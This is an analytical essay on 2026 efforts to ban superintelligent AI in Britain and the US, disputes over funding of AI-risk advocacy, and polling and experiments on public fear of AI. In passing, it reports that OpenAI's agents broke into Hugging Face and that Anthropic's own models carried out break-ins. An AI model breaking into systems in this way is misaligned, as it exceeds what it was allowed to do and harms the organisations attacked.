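ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* says that the group wrote the text with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, and that supportive lawmakers would introduce it "soon". Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September 2026. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, also credits ControlAI with drafting the bill.

The parliamentary record is less explicit about ControlAI's role. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists a Ten Minute Rule Motion called "Artificial superintelligence" for that day but doesn't mention the group. In the motion, a short speech asking leave to bring in a bill, Sobel thanked ControlAI for its "support with the Bill". ControlAI had produced the draft, but a listener could have taken "support" to mean advice or publicity.

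According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". This definition might include a program that excelled only at sabotaging power stations and exclude one that surpassed every scientist. The bill would also give ministers powers to monitor and restrict "precursors", and require Britain to seek an international ban.

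*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government refused to back the bill but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, because Parliament gives them little time. This one was due for its second reading, the first full debate, on 13 November. It was unlikely to get much further, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

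### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders announced his own proposal to ban superintelligent AI on 3 September, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He introduced it in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Representative Greg Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House a day later. Both bills went to committee.

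ControlAI advised on Sanders and Casar's bill to ban artificial superintelligence but did not write it, according to both Perrigo (2026) in TIME, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, and a Turkish article from Mynet, *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. Wired reported that ControlAI's American division had "provided input". Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, names no outside group. Brad Sherman was more open about outside advice when he announced his own bill, saying he had developed it in consultation with Nate Soares, co-author of a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone.

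The sponsors' summary classes a system as superintelligence if its abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if it could easily be modified to reach that level. This is very nearly the working definition of AGI. If Greg Brockman was right that OpenAI had reached AGI, its newest model might have been illegal under this wording on the day Sanders announced the ban. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes a higher bar, AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields. A court would have to apply the text of the act, but most voters and reporters will see only a summary.

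The bill would also pause work on every system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. People who recklessly broke some provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Several AI company employees endorsed the bill, though their expectations also differed. An OpenAI researcher says in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", while a Google DeepMind engineer calls catastrophe the most likely outcome.

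Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and Sanders plans to revive his in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. By then the Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat supported the ban, which is doubtful, an override would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

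### How much did ControlAI change?

Legislators themselves have confirmed their contact with ControlAI. Fairfax and Sobel did so, and Lord Hunt thanked the group in the January debate when he asked ministers about an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

The evidence of adoption in Britain is about as strong as such evidence gets, and it supports the highest grade for one limited decision. Sobel, a member of parliament, introduced a bill that ControlAI had written. The group had published the draft and invited members to take it up, so this bill would almost certainly not have existed without ControlAI. Sobel might have proposed something similar on his own, but he had already worked with the group on an amendment giving ministers power to shut down data centres in an emergency, described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

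Miotti says that ControlAI had shown congressional offices in both parties a draft that would prohibit superintelligence but let other AI development continue. Sanders and Casar did not follow this narrower design. They included a pause on all advanced development, which Sanders had already been demanding. Their proposal does match ControlAI's in banning superintelligence and seeking an international agreement, but the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement had already made a ban familiar, so they may not have taken that idea from ControlAI.

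It is even harder to credit anyone with changes in government policy. In November 2025 a British minister told the Lords that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records. Ten months later ministers were exploring targeted measures but had rejected the shutdown power and the ban. In between, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had admitted to break-ins by its own models. PauseAI UK was also lobbying, as well as ControlAI. PauseAI UK (2026) told Parliament that it had helped organise a debate on AI safety in December 2025 and coordinated a letter signed by more than 60 politicians. A government paper proposing a measure, dated after a ControlAI briefing but before the July attack, would separate these causes, but ministers have not published one.

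## The 2026 dispute over who pays for AI warnings

On 8 September 2026, the day Alex Sobel introduced his bill in London, a 27-year-old British researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, images and code. He wrote that both companies were racing to build AI that improves itself and were gambling with everyone's lives, and that the people building it believed it could kill us all by the end of the decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Coxon's post drew more than 115 million views, and critics soon asked who was behind it.

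### From a resignation to a White House memo

Sacks and his allies were making this accusation before Coxon resigned. In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he described as a $1 billion plot by a network of effective altruists, according to the Fortune reporter Eva Roytburg (2025). The same month the Washington Examiner published investigations of fellowships, linked to effective altruism, for journalists and government advisers.

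Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace of development on 12 September. Trump repeatedly called the warnings a "hoax" and predicted that the people making them would turn out to be working against America's interests, according to Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026). By 15 September, senior administration figures were attacking effective altruism by name, according to Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026).

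Two more reports followed on 17 September. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an official effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that organisations warning about AI had financial backing from allies of Anthropic.

That month the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism" over a picture of Trump saluting. The philosopher Peter Singer writes in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that he first took it for satire. Sacks had made his charge ten months before the post, although The New Republic claims that the post started the conflict.

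On 24 September Axios published *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), which reported on an effort to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". Yáñez-Richards of the Spanish news agency EFE, citing Axios, wrote that a memo attacking effective altruism as alarmist, globalist and cult-like had circulated in the White House that week. AFP later called it "a White House memo", but its circulation there does not show that anyone there wrote it. On 27 September *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner* (Curi, 2026) described a briefing designed to make Amodei look bad to the president.

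The dispute then moved to who should inspect AI companies. Sacks had complained on X that METR was too close to Anthropic to be independent, and he now argued on his podcast that professional auditors should do the work instead of nonprofits. Soon after the X post, Anthropic announced an outside evaluation team with the consultancy Accenture, according to World Journal's *川普盟友將提出AI危險警告的倡議聲音 變得邊緣化*, a Chinese-language summary of a Washington Post report of 6 October. Anthropic may have been giving way to pressure, but the timing doesn't prove it, and Anthropic gave METR employee-level access the same month. Unlike METR, consultancies normally take fees from the companies they examine.

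Singer answered the attacks on effective altruism by pointing to the movement's charitable record, including GiveWell's estimate that donations to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives. Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that it would be "false to say EA is AI safety", because global health has received much more of the movement's money for years. AFP's report, which Khaleej Times published on 9 November as *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), also quotes Sjir Hoeijmakers of the charity platform Giving What We Can, who thinks it is good that the movement has no leader or spokesperson.

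These are fair replies to the memo's complaint, as AFP quoted it, that the movement prefers to save "shrimp over families", but they don't answer a charge about AI groups in particular. A donor who buys malaria nets can still dominate the funding of AI journalism, and a few donors can still have a lot of influence over a movement that has no leader.

### The case for a coordinated campaign

The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, has published the most detailed version of the charge. It claims that people and groups tied to effective altruism ran a premeditated campaign that used the Hugging Face attack, the open letter Pacing the Frontier and Coxon's resignation to push for a government-mandated slowdown. The newspaper doesn't accuse them of causing the attack, so any plan to exploit it must have begun afterwards.

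Some of the evidence is about shared donors. Encode AI, one of two nonprofits that helped to organise the letter, takes money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. So does Redwood Research, which investigated the attack with METR and has also received money from Coefficient Giving. Shared donors are weak evidence of planning, because a few donors fund much of the field. If nine in ten AI safety groups took money from at least one of these three, four groups picked at random would all do so about two-thirds of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), even if they had never spoken to each other.

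The Stanford Review also makes a mistake about the funders. It writes that Jaan Tallinn founded and currently leads both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which makes two donors look like one. Max Tegmark heads the institute, and Tallinn was one of its several co-founders.

The Stanford Review also makes an error about Steven Adler, a leader of Guidelight AI Standards, the other nonprofit behind the letter. It ties him to Anthropic because he gave money to Jobs and Democracy, a political committee that gets most of its money from Public First Action, a campaign group that the Review describes as "primarily funded by Anthropic". But Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, of which Anthropic had given $20 million, or at most a quarter.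 Anthropic had also barred the use of its gift to influence federal elections, so the money that reached the committee should have come from other donors.

Past jobs are somewhat better evidence, since former colleagues know whom to contact. Page Hedley of Guidelight was a director at Longview Philanthropy, an EA grant-maker, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the METR and Redwood investigation, came from Coefficient Giving. Adler came from the Roots of Progress Institute, which is a strange job to cite because the institute promotes technological progress. Some of the personal ties are relevant. Cotra's husband, Paul Christiano, once shared a home with Amodei, which would have given them a way to pass on a message. Others are merely embarrassing, such as the article's report of whom the head of Redwood used to date.

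The same method would implicate The Stanford Review. Peter Thiel founded the newspaper as a student and later co-founded Palantir. Another Palantir co-founder, Joe Lonsdale, gives money to political committees that oppose strict AI laws. These connections don't show that Palantir planned the article.

The best evidence is that some people seem to have known about Coxon's thread in advance. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted it. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, and Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* both reposted the thread within 15 minutes. They could have found it by searching for his name after reading the interview, but more likely someone had told them to expect it.

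Coxon's own account also makes it very probable that he had help with publicity. He says that he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community, who quickly amplified his statements, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Companies and government departments also brief reporters before an announcement, and a man with no followers who wanted to be heard had good reason to do the same.

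Help with one announcement does not establish a joint plan that also covered a letter with 1,300 signatures, METR's report and Amodei's essay, and the Stanford Review offers no message, schedule or witness linking them. Its theory also has to explain why Coxon's thread condemned Anthropic along with OpenAI, why OpenAI gave METR the access it needed, and why Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run rival companies, endorsed the essay within hours. A simpler explanation is that they were all reacting to the same attack and then to one another.

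Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build AGI, suspects that Coxon was an effective altruist first and took jobs at the companies to change them from inside (Goertzel, 2026, *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*). He cites Coxon's fellowship at Newspeak House, a London college of "political technology", and a $20,159 scholarship from the Good Ventures Foundation, though he admits the exact figure is "online gossip at this point".

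Coxon read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and later mixed with London's rationalists, a community based online that prizes rigorous reasoning and overlaps with EA. But he also spent three years making models more capable, which would be strange for an infiltrator who wanted to slow them down. A friend once tried to talk him out of pretraining because it was dangerous, and he stayed. A former colleague remembers him as a "normal researcher", and even Goertzel thinks his fear is heartfelt.

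Nobody has published any of the following evidence about coordination. Messages written before 8 September in which Coxon, Encode and people at METR or Anthropic agreed on dates or wording would confirm it, as would a shared publicity plan or an invoice for carrying one out. Proof that Coxon had decided to resign before he approached any advocate would refute the claim that advocates arranged his exit. August drafts of Amodei's essay would show that he didn't write it in response to the thread, but not whether he knew the thread was coming.

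### Money for journalists and candidates

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism runs a one-year fellowship, with three months of training and nine months in a newsroom. Its *Fellowship* page lists CBS News, MIT Technology Review and TIME among past hosts. According to *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, Manifund's entry in a database of AI safety grants, the centre has received about $26 million since 2022, 89% of it from Coefficient Giving and 8% from Jaan Tallinn.

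In early October the Tarbell Center promised to spend $10 million on AI journalism by the end of 2027, as first reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026). According to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), $480,000 will go to *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and another $250,000 will go to NPR.

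A centre that depends on one donor for nine-tenths of its money has a reason to choose fellows and projects the donor would like. It is unclear whether this affects the news. TIME has hosted Tarbell fellows and interviewed Coxon, but that doesn't show that a fellow wrote the interview or that an editor would otherwise have turned it down. A useful test would be to have readers compare fellows' articles with their colleagues' articles on the same AI stories, without knowing who wrote which.

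OpenAI and Microsoft support a programme at the Lenfest Institute, a journalism charity, that helps newspapers build AI products. One member, the San Francisco Standard, received $150,000 from the institute, according to Gazetteer SF's *San Francisco Standard is going ‘AI-native’*. Tarbell's grants bear more directly on coverage because they pay for reporting about AI, while the Lenfest money pays for work with it. But an editor whose new app depends on OpenAI's support also has a reason not to annoy OpenAI.

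Election spending is much larger. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must name its donors. Some nonprofits can campaign on issues without naming theirs, and critics call their funds "dark money". Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future, a super PAC network that favours light regulation, had raised more than $140 million with its affiliates by April. The network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, cultivated social media influencers through undisclosed adverts, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a hostile campaign group's press release that relies on a Wired investigation.

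| Side | Money | Sum | Date | Donors named? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Grants received by the Tarbell Center | $26 million | 2022–26 | Yes | Manifund |
| Warnings | Tarbell's pledge to AI journalism | $10 million | October 2026 | Yes | Tani |
| Warnings | Safety groups' payments to video creators | No total known | – | – | – |
| Warnings | Anthropic's gift to Public First Action | $20 million | By June 2026 | Yes | Axios |
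| Warnings | Everything raised by Public First Action, including that gift | Over $80 million | June 2026 | In part | Axios |
| Industry | Leading the Future and affiliates | Over $140 million | April 2026 | Super PACs yes, nonprofit no | Axios |
| Industry | Build American AI's campaign with influencers | No total known | May 2026 | No | The Tech Oversight Project |
| Industry | OpenAI's support for newsrooms through Lenfest | OpenAI's share not known | Since 2024 | Yes | Gazetteer SF |
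| Both | Gifts from AI companies and their leaders and investors to election groups | Over $180 million | September 2026 | Yes | Campaign Legal Center |

The last figure comes from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). It is the combined amount that AI developers, "like OpenAI and Anthropic", and individuals such as Altman, Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave to industry-affiliated super PACs and dark money groups active before the 2026 midterm elections. Since Anthropic is among the donors, the total presumably includes its $20 million for the safety side, so it would be wrong to quote it as the sum spent against regulation or to add it to the other rows. It also counts money given, much of which the groups had not yet spent. AI-focused super PACs had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by June, according to Michigan Public's *An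 AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

Each side hides something different. When Transformer examined the finances of Public First Action, a nonprofit, Anthropic was its only publicly known donor. At least $5.5 million the group had passed to super PACs came from people it would not identify, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. This is awkward for a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI issue. The ban on using Anthropic's $20 million gift in federal elections matters less than it seems, because the gift can pay for other work and free up other donors' money to spend on candidates.

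Leading the Future names its super PAC donors, who include Brockman, his wife Anna and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Build American AI can keep its donors secret, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) explained when the group launched. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes an official complaint, made in May, which alleges that two super PACs in the same network used shell companies to conceal what they buy. The center, which wrote the complaint, campaigns for stricter election law.

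Both sides also conflate companies with the people who work for them. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, donated to Public First Action's political committees, and Brockman, OpenAI's president, donated to Leading the Future in a "personal capacity". OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms. Anyone who attributes Leike's donation to his employer should do the same with Brockman's.

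### Do companies profit from fear?

The most cynical account of the warnings is that the big AI companies frighten people to get rules only they can afford to follow. The partisan newsletter Dossier argues that compliance costs would shut out small competitors and let the leaders "pull the ladder up behind them". It reports that JD Vance described the companies' appeal for regulation as a possible "Trojan horse".

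The companies have a motive. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, and the leaders of both now call for outside evaluators and a coordinated pace. Anthropic has paid for a campaign for safeguards. The Stanford Review ranks it first among contributors to Jay Obernolte and second among those to Ted Lieu, two congressmen who introduced AI bills soon after the Hugging Face attack. But a company that sincerely feared its product would also fund such campaigns and politicians, so these facts fit both the cynical account and the innocent one.

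Coxon's resignation is harder to reconcile with the theory. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owns OpenAI equity, but someone trying to raise its value would be unlikely to accuse OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. He also said that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety, which would be an odd thing to concede if he wanted to cause a panic. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August and later gave a similar warning. Their departures are good evidence that both men mean what they say, but weaker evidence about the sincerity of Anthropic's executives.

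Coxon also claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in public to seem reasonable but admit their fears in private, according to the Turkish translation of his thread in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. If fear were a sales technique, they should be voicing it in public. But outsiders can't check what he heard in private, and some senior people are no longer restrained. Hubinger publicly endorsed the thread, and Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

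The industry's political spending is the strongest evidence against the claim that OpenAI's leaders want burdensome rules to crush start-ups. OpenAI's president is helping to fund opponents of such rules. Leading the Future wants a single federal framework that would override stronger state rules on matters such as consumer protection and liability, according to Citation Needed, a project that tracks AI election spending. By April, the network had raised seven times as much as Anthropic gave to Public First Action. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes related campaigns against AI laws, run by former staff of a Republican consulting firm.

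A more modest version of the theory is still consistent with this evidence. One light federal law might suit the largest companies better than fifty state laws, and executives who talk gravely about danger are likely to be asked to help write it. These executives could be frightened and still steer the law in their own favour. The test is which clauses each company supports once a bill is proposed. It would count against the theory if a company supported liability for its own accidents or audits it could not veto, and in the theory's favour if it supported only duties that mainly burden smaller competitors.

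The people who dismiss the warnings also have money at stake. Jensen Huang, who called the doomers' campaign "made up", sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown. Shyam Sankar, who likened the safety movement to Marxism-Leninism, is Palantir's chief technology officer, and Sacks is a venture capitalist.

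## What is known about the effect on public beliefs

David Sacks and the groups he attacks agree that warnings about AI change what the public believes. He blames an organised campaign for the public's distrust of AI, and the groups pay video creators because they expect videos to change minds. Both could be wrong. People may instead have become worried because AI agents broke into companies, because they fear for their jobs, or because they grew up with films about killer machines.

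Polls also measure four different opinions: that AGI is near, that AI threatens humanity, that companies should slow down, and that AI matters enough to affect a vote. Someone could expect AGI by 2030 and look forward to it, or fear that AI will cause extinction but still vote on other issues, such as grocery prices.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Pollsters know least about whether the public thinks AGI is near. Our World in Data says that comparable long-run surveys about AI are rare. It publishes one in which the polling company YouGov asks Americans whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. Because the question has no time frame, people who answer yes may still think this is centuries away.

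Many other polls cover AI and human survival. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how concerned people are. The London firm Public First asked how large the risk is in a poll for Politico, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the American results. The Argument, an online magazine, asked voters whether extinction was likely. Guardrails Action, a group that wants strong AI regulation, polled voters in three states with Data for Progress, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*.

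| Poll | Dates and sample (2026) | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September; adults | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |
| Public First for Politico, in The Blaze | 13–15 September; 2,064 adults | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
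| Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, in Common Dreams | Before the November elections; over 3,000 likely voters | Whether AI "could eventually" put humanity's survival at risk | 65%, 61% and 60% agreed in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June; 3,008 voters | Whether AI is likely to cause extinction | About a quarter said likely |

Much of the gap between 73% and a quarter probably comes from the wording. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can be very concerned about it, agree that it "could eventually" happen, and still call it unlikely. The Politico poll is more informative because it asked how large the risk was, but reporters can still describe the answers imprecisely. According to the summary of The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of respondents warned of "moderate risk", but 26%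 chose "moderate" and 63% chose "moderate" or a higher level of risk.

More people worry about humans misusing AI than about rogue AI. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

Since 2023, YouGov has repeatedly asked people how concerned they are that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In its first large poll that year, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% of 1,989 adults by November (YouGov, 2023). In late 2024 it was 36% of 1,110, according to MarketingProfs, and it began to rise again in 2025. Concern therefore fell in the year after the Bletchley Park summit, while the first government institutes were starting work and politicians were meeting in Seoul. If these institutes and summits increased public concern, something else reduced it by more.

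The later rise in concern was also uneven between liberals and conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported in September 2026 that the share of liberals who were concerned had risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share of conservatives had gone from 45% to 44%. A message that frightened everyone who heard it would have raised concern in both groups. Conservatives may have heard it less often, or heard Trump call it a hoax, or liberals may have come to distrust AI companies as the companies grew closer to Trump. The poll doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

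Support for slowing down also varies with the options a poll offers. When Quinnipiac offered four, 47% chose to slow down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55% called slowing down a good thing and 13% called it a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In Politico's poll, 48% chose a pause and 31% chose carrying on. Its wording made a pause harder to choose, because that answer also included the claim that AI was already advanced enough, according to the Ukrainian site Irtafax. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarized its own September poll as showing that people wanted to slow development but not stop it.

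Public First asked the same questions in the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, and support for a pause was between 45% and 51% in all six countries. American donors and super PACs spend much less on persuading Spaniards than Americans, so their money is unlikely to be the main reason people want a pause, though it could still affect opinion in Spain through American news.

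This worry has had little effect on how people plan to vote. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reported in October that 44% of registered voters considered AI very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy. AI came 11th of 16 issues. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. Even if all of them thought extinction likely, at least three-quarters of the voters who thought extinction likely must have put two other issues first. These voters may believe this less firmly than their answer suggests, or they may doubt that voting can do anything about it.

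### The rise in autumn 2026

The pollster David Shor ranked AI 22nd in importance among 39 issues, about level with crime. His firm, Blue Rose Research, gathers public opinion data for Democrats (Ramamurti, 2025, *A Conversation with David Shor of Blue Rose Research*). In posts quoted by Zvi, Shor wrote that the salience of AI had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. He also reported that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The posts, as quoted, give no sample size or dates.

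In Blue Rose Research's survey of 8,559 people from 22 to 25 January, reported in *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), AI ranked 29th of 39 issues. It then rose seven places in about eight months. A change in rank doesn't show how much opinion changed. In Pew's list, for example, abortion, guns, AI and the size of government were all between 43% and 46%, so three more points would have lifted AI from 11th place to 9th. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* used Blue Rose's polling to call AI a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion, which can be true even with AI in 29th place if those three issues rank lower.

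Independent pollsters found less change in opinions of AI. At the end of September, 53% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. If the August sample was about the same size, chance could produce a difference of almost four points. But 69% of respondents had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The September warnings seem to have made people pay more attention to AI without greatly changing their opinion of it.

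### Polls that advocates pay for

On human survival, the poll sponsored by the campaign group Guardrails Action was no more alarming than independent polls. Its figures of 60% to 65% are close to Politico's 63% and below Quinnipiac's 73%, although the questions and the voters differed.

Sponsors have more room to influence how the answers are grouped. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the call for a ban on superintelligence, reported that most Americans were not "bought in" to expert-level AI. That group combined people who would never allow such AI with people who would allow it once someone had confirmed it was safe and controllable. Many engineers at AI companies would presumably choose the second answer. The institute also reported that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm if developed "without proper safeguards", though people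 would probably say the same about aircraft developed without them.

Critics of advocacy polls can be selective too. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, accused Blue Rose of leading with an alarming number (69% thought AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful) and burying a balanced one (44% were optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic). Blue Rose's slides show both numbers under a heading that says Americans "aren't wholly anti-AI". ITIF called the 44% figure "actual public sentiment", but a second question in the slides, about AI's long-term impact on society, found less optimism, with 18% optimistic and 39% pessimistic.

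The think tank's stronger complaint was that Blue Rose had tested a political advert claiming that AI is "projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years, a figure it said had no credible basis. A false claim may well persuade people, but its success in a test is weak evidence of whether accurate warnings do.

### What experiments have found

Experiments can show whether a message changes people's beliefs because researchers randomly choose who sees it. The groups otherwise differ only by chance, so a later difference in their answers is probably due to the message.

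Hoes and Gilardi ran experiments to test the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), they found that exposure to existential-risk narratives raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about current harms. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, which assumes that each person has a fixed amount of worry. But people can easily say they are very concerned about both, so a stricter test would ask them to divide a fixed sum of public money between preventing catastrophe and, for example, policing biased hiring software.

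Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential policy agendas leave documented harms less visible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) answers that such arguments need evidence for every causal step. Critics who say that extinction talk increased investment in AI, for example, have to rule out the simpler explanation that ChatGPT increased both.

A change of opinion may not lead to political action. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* describes tests in several countries of competing political narratives about AI's economic effects. The narratives moved people's policy preferences in the expected direction but made them less willing to take part in political mobilisation and less supportive of the most extreme petitions. The messages were about the economy rather than extinction, but the result may help explain why few people base their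 vote on AI even though many worry about it.

Blue Rose tested over 1,000 social media videos between January 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that populist messages about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. The firm measured support for a party, so its results don't show whether viewers came to believe that AGI was near or dangerous.

### One evening at Harvard

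On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public lecture at Harvard by Nate Soares about his book on superintelligence. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Attendees took the same anonymous survey before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers of the 89 people who completed both surveys.

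The survey adapted AI Impacts' general question about extinction by telling people to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 gave a higher answer afterwards, 6 a lower one and 54 the same one. Answers rose most, by an average of 12 points, among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, none of whom lowered their answer. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

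The audience was very unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, compared with 70% of voters in a July 2023 national poll. Nearly half of the 89 said they had already heard a great deal about the arguments or were experts. People who attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may be easier to persuade than people who wouldn't attend, or harder if they have already made up their minds.

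There was also no control group. Only about an hour passed between the first and second answers, so the evening itself, rather than some outside event, is the most likely cause of the change. A control group would have shown how much answers drift when people are asked the same question twice, though not how many people felt they ought to agree with the speaker they had just heard.

Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who took the first survey was

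6.4 × 89 / 129 = 4.4 points.

Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience before it went home, so they measured only a first reaction, and nobody knows what those people thought later. The study also can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the speaker. An AISI official or an OpenAI executive might have persuaded more or fewer people with the same words.

### How far one video can reach

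Even a persuasive message has little effect on national opinion if few people see it. ControlAI's own YouTube videos received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, while a single paid collaboration with a creator received 1.6 million. The United States has roughly 267 million adults. If every view came from a different American adult, the video reached

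1.6 / 267 = 0.6%

of them. Suppose it also raised the share of its viewers who believe that AI threatens humanity by ten percentage points, which would be a very large effect for one video. The national figure would then rise by

0.6% × 10 = 0.06 points.

The true effect is almost certainly smaller, because some viewers were children, some lived abroad and some watched twice. No ordinary poll could detect it, because a pollster would have to interview more than five million people before the video and as many again afterwards to tell a rise of 0.06 points from chance.

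The same calculation gives a much higher upper limit for the effect of Jacob Coxon's resignation thread. If each of its 115 million views came from a different American adult, the thread would have reached 43% of American adults, and a ten-point shift among them would move the national figure by 4.3 points. But the views came from all over the world, and someone who scrolled past the post may count as a view.

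The calculation leaves out everything that happens after someone watches a video. Viewers talk to their families, though this adds little at first. Even if each viewer persuaded two other people half as strongly, the effect would only double, to 0.12 points. News coverage can add far more, because it may reach people who would never have clicked on the video. People also see many messages over the years, and a later message may persuade them only because they saw the earlier ones.

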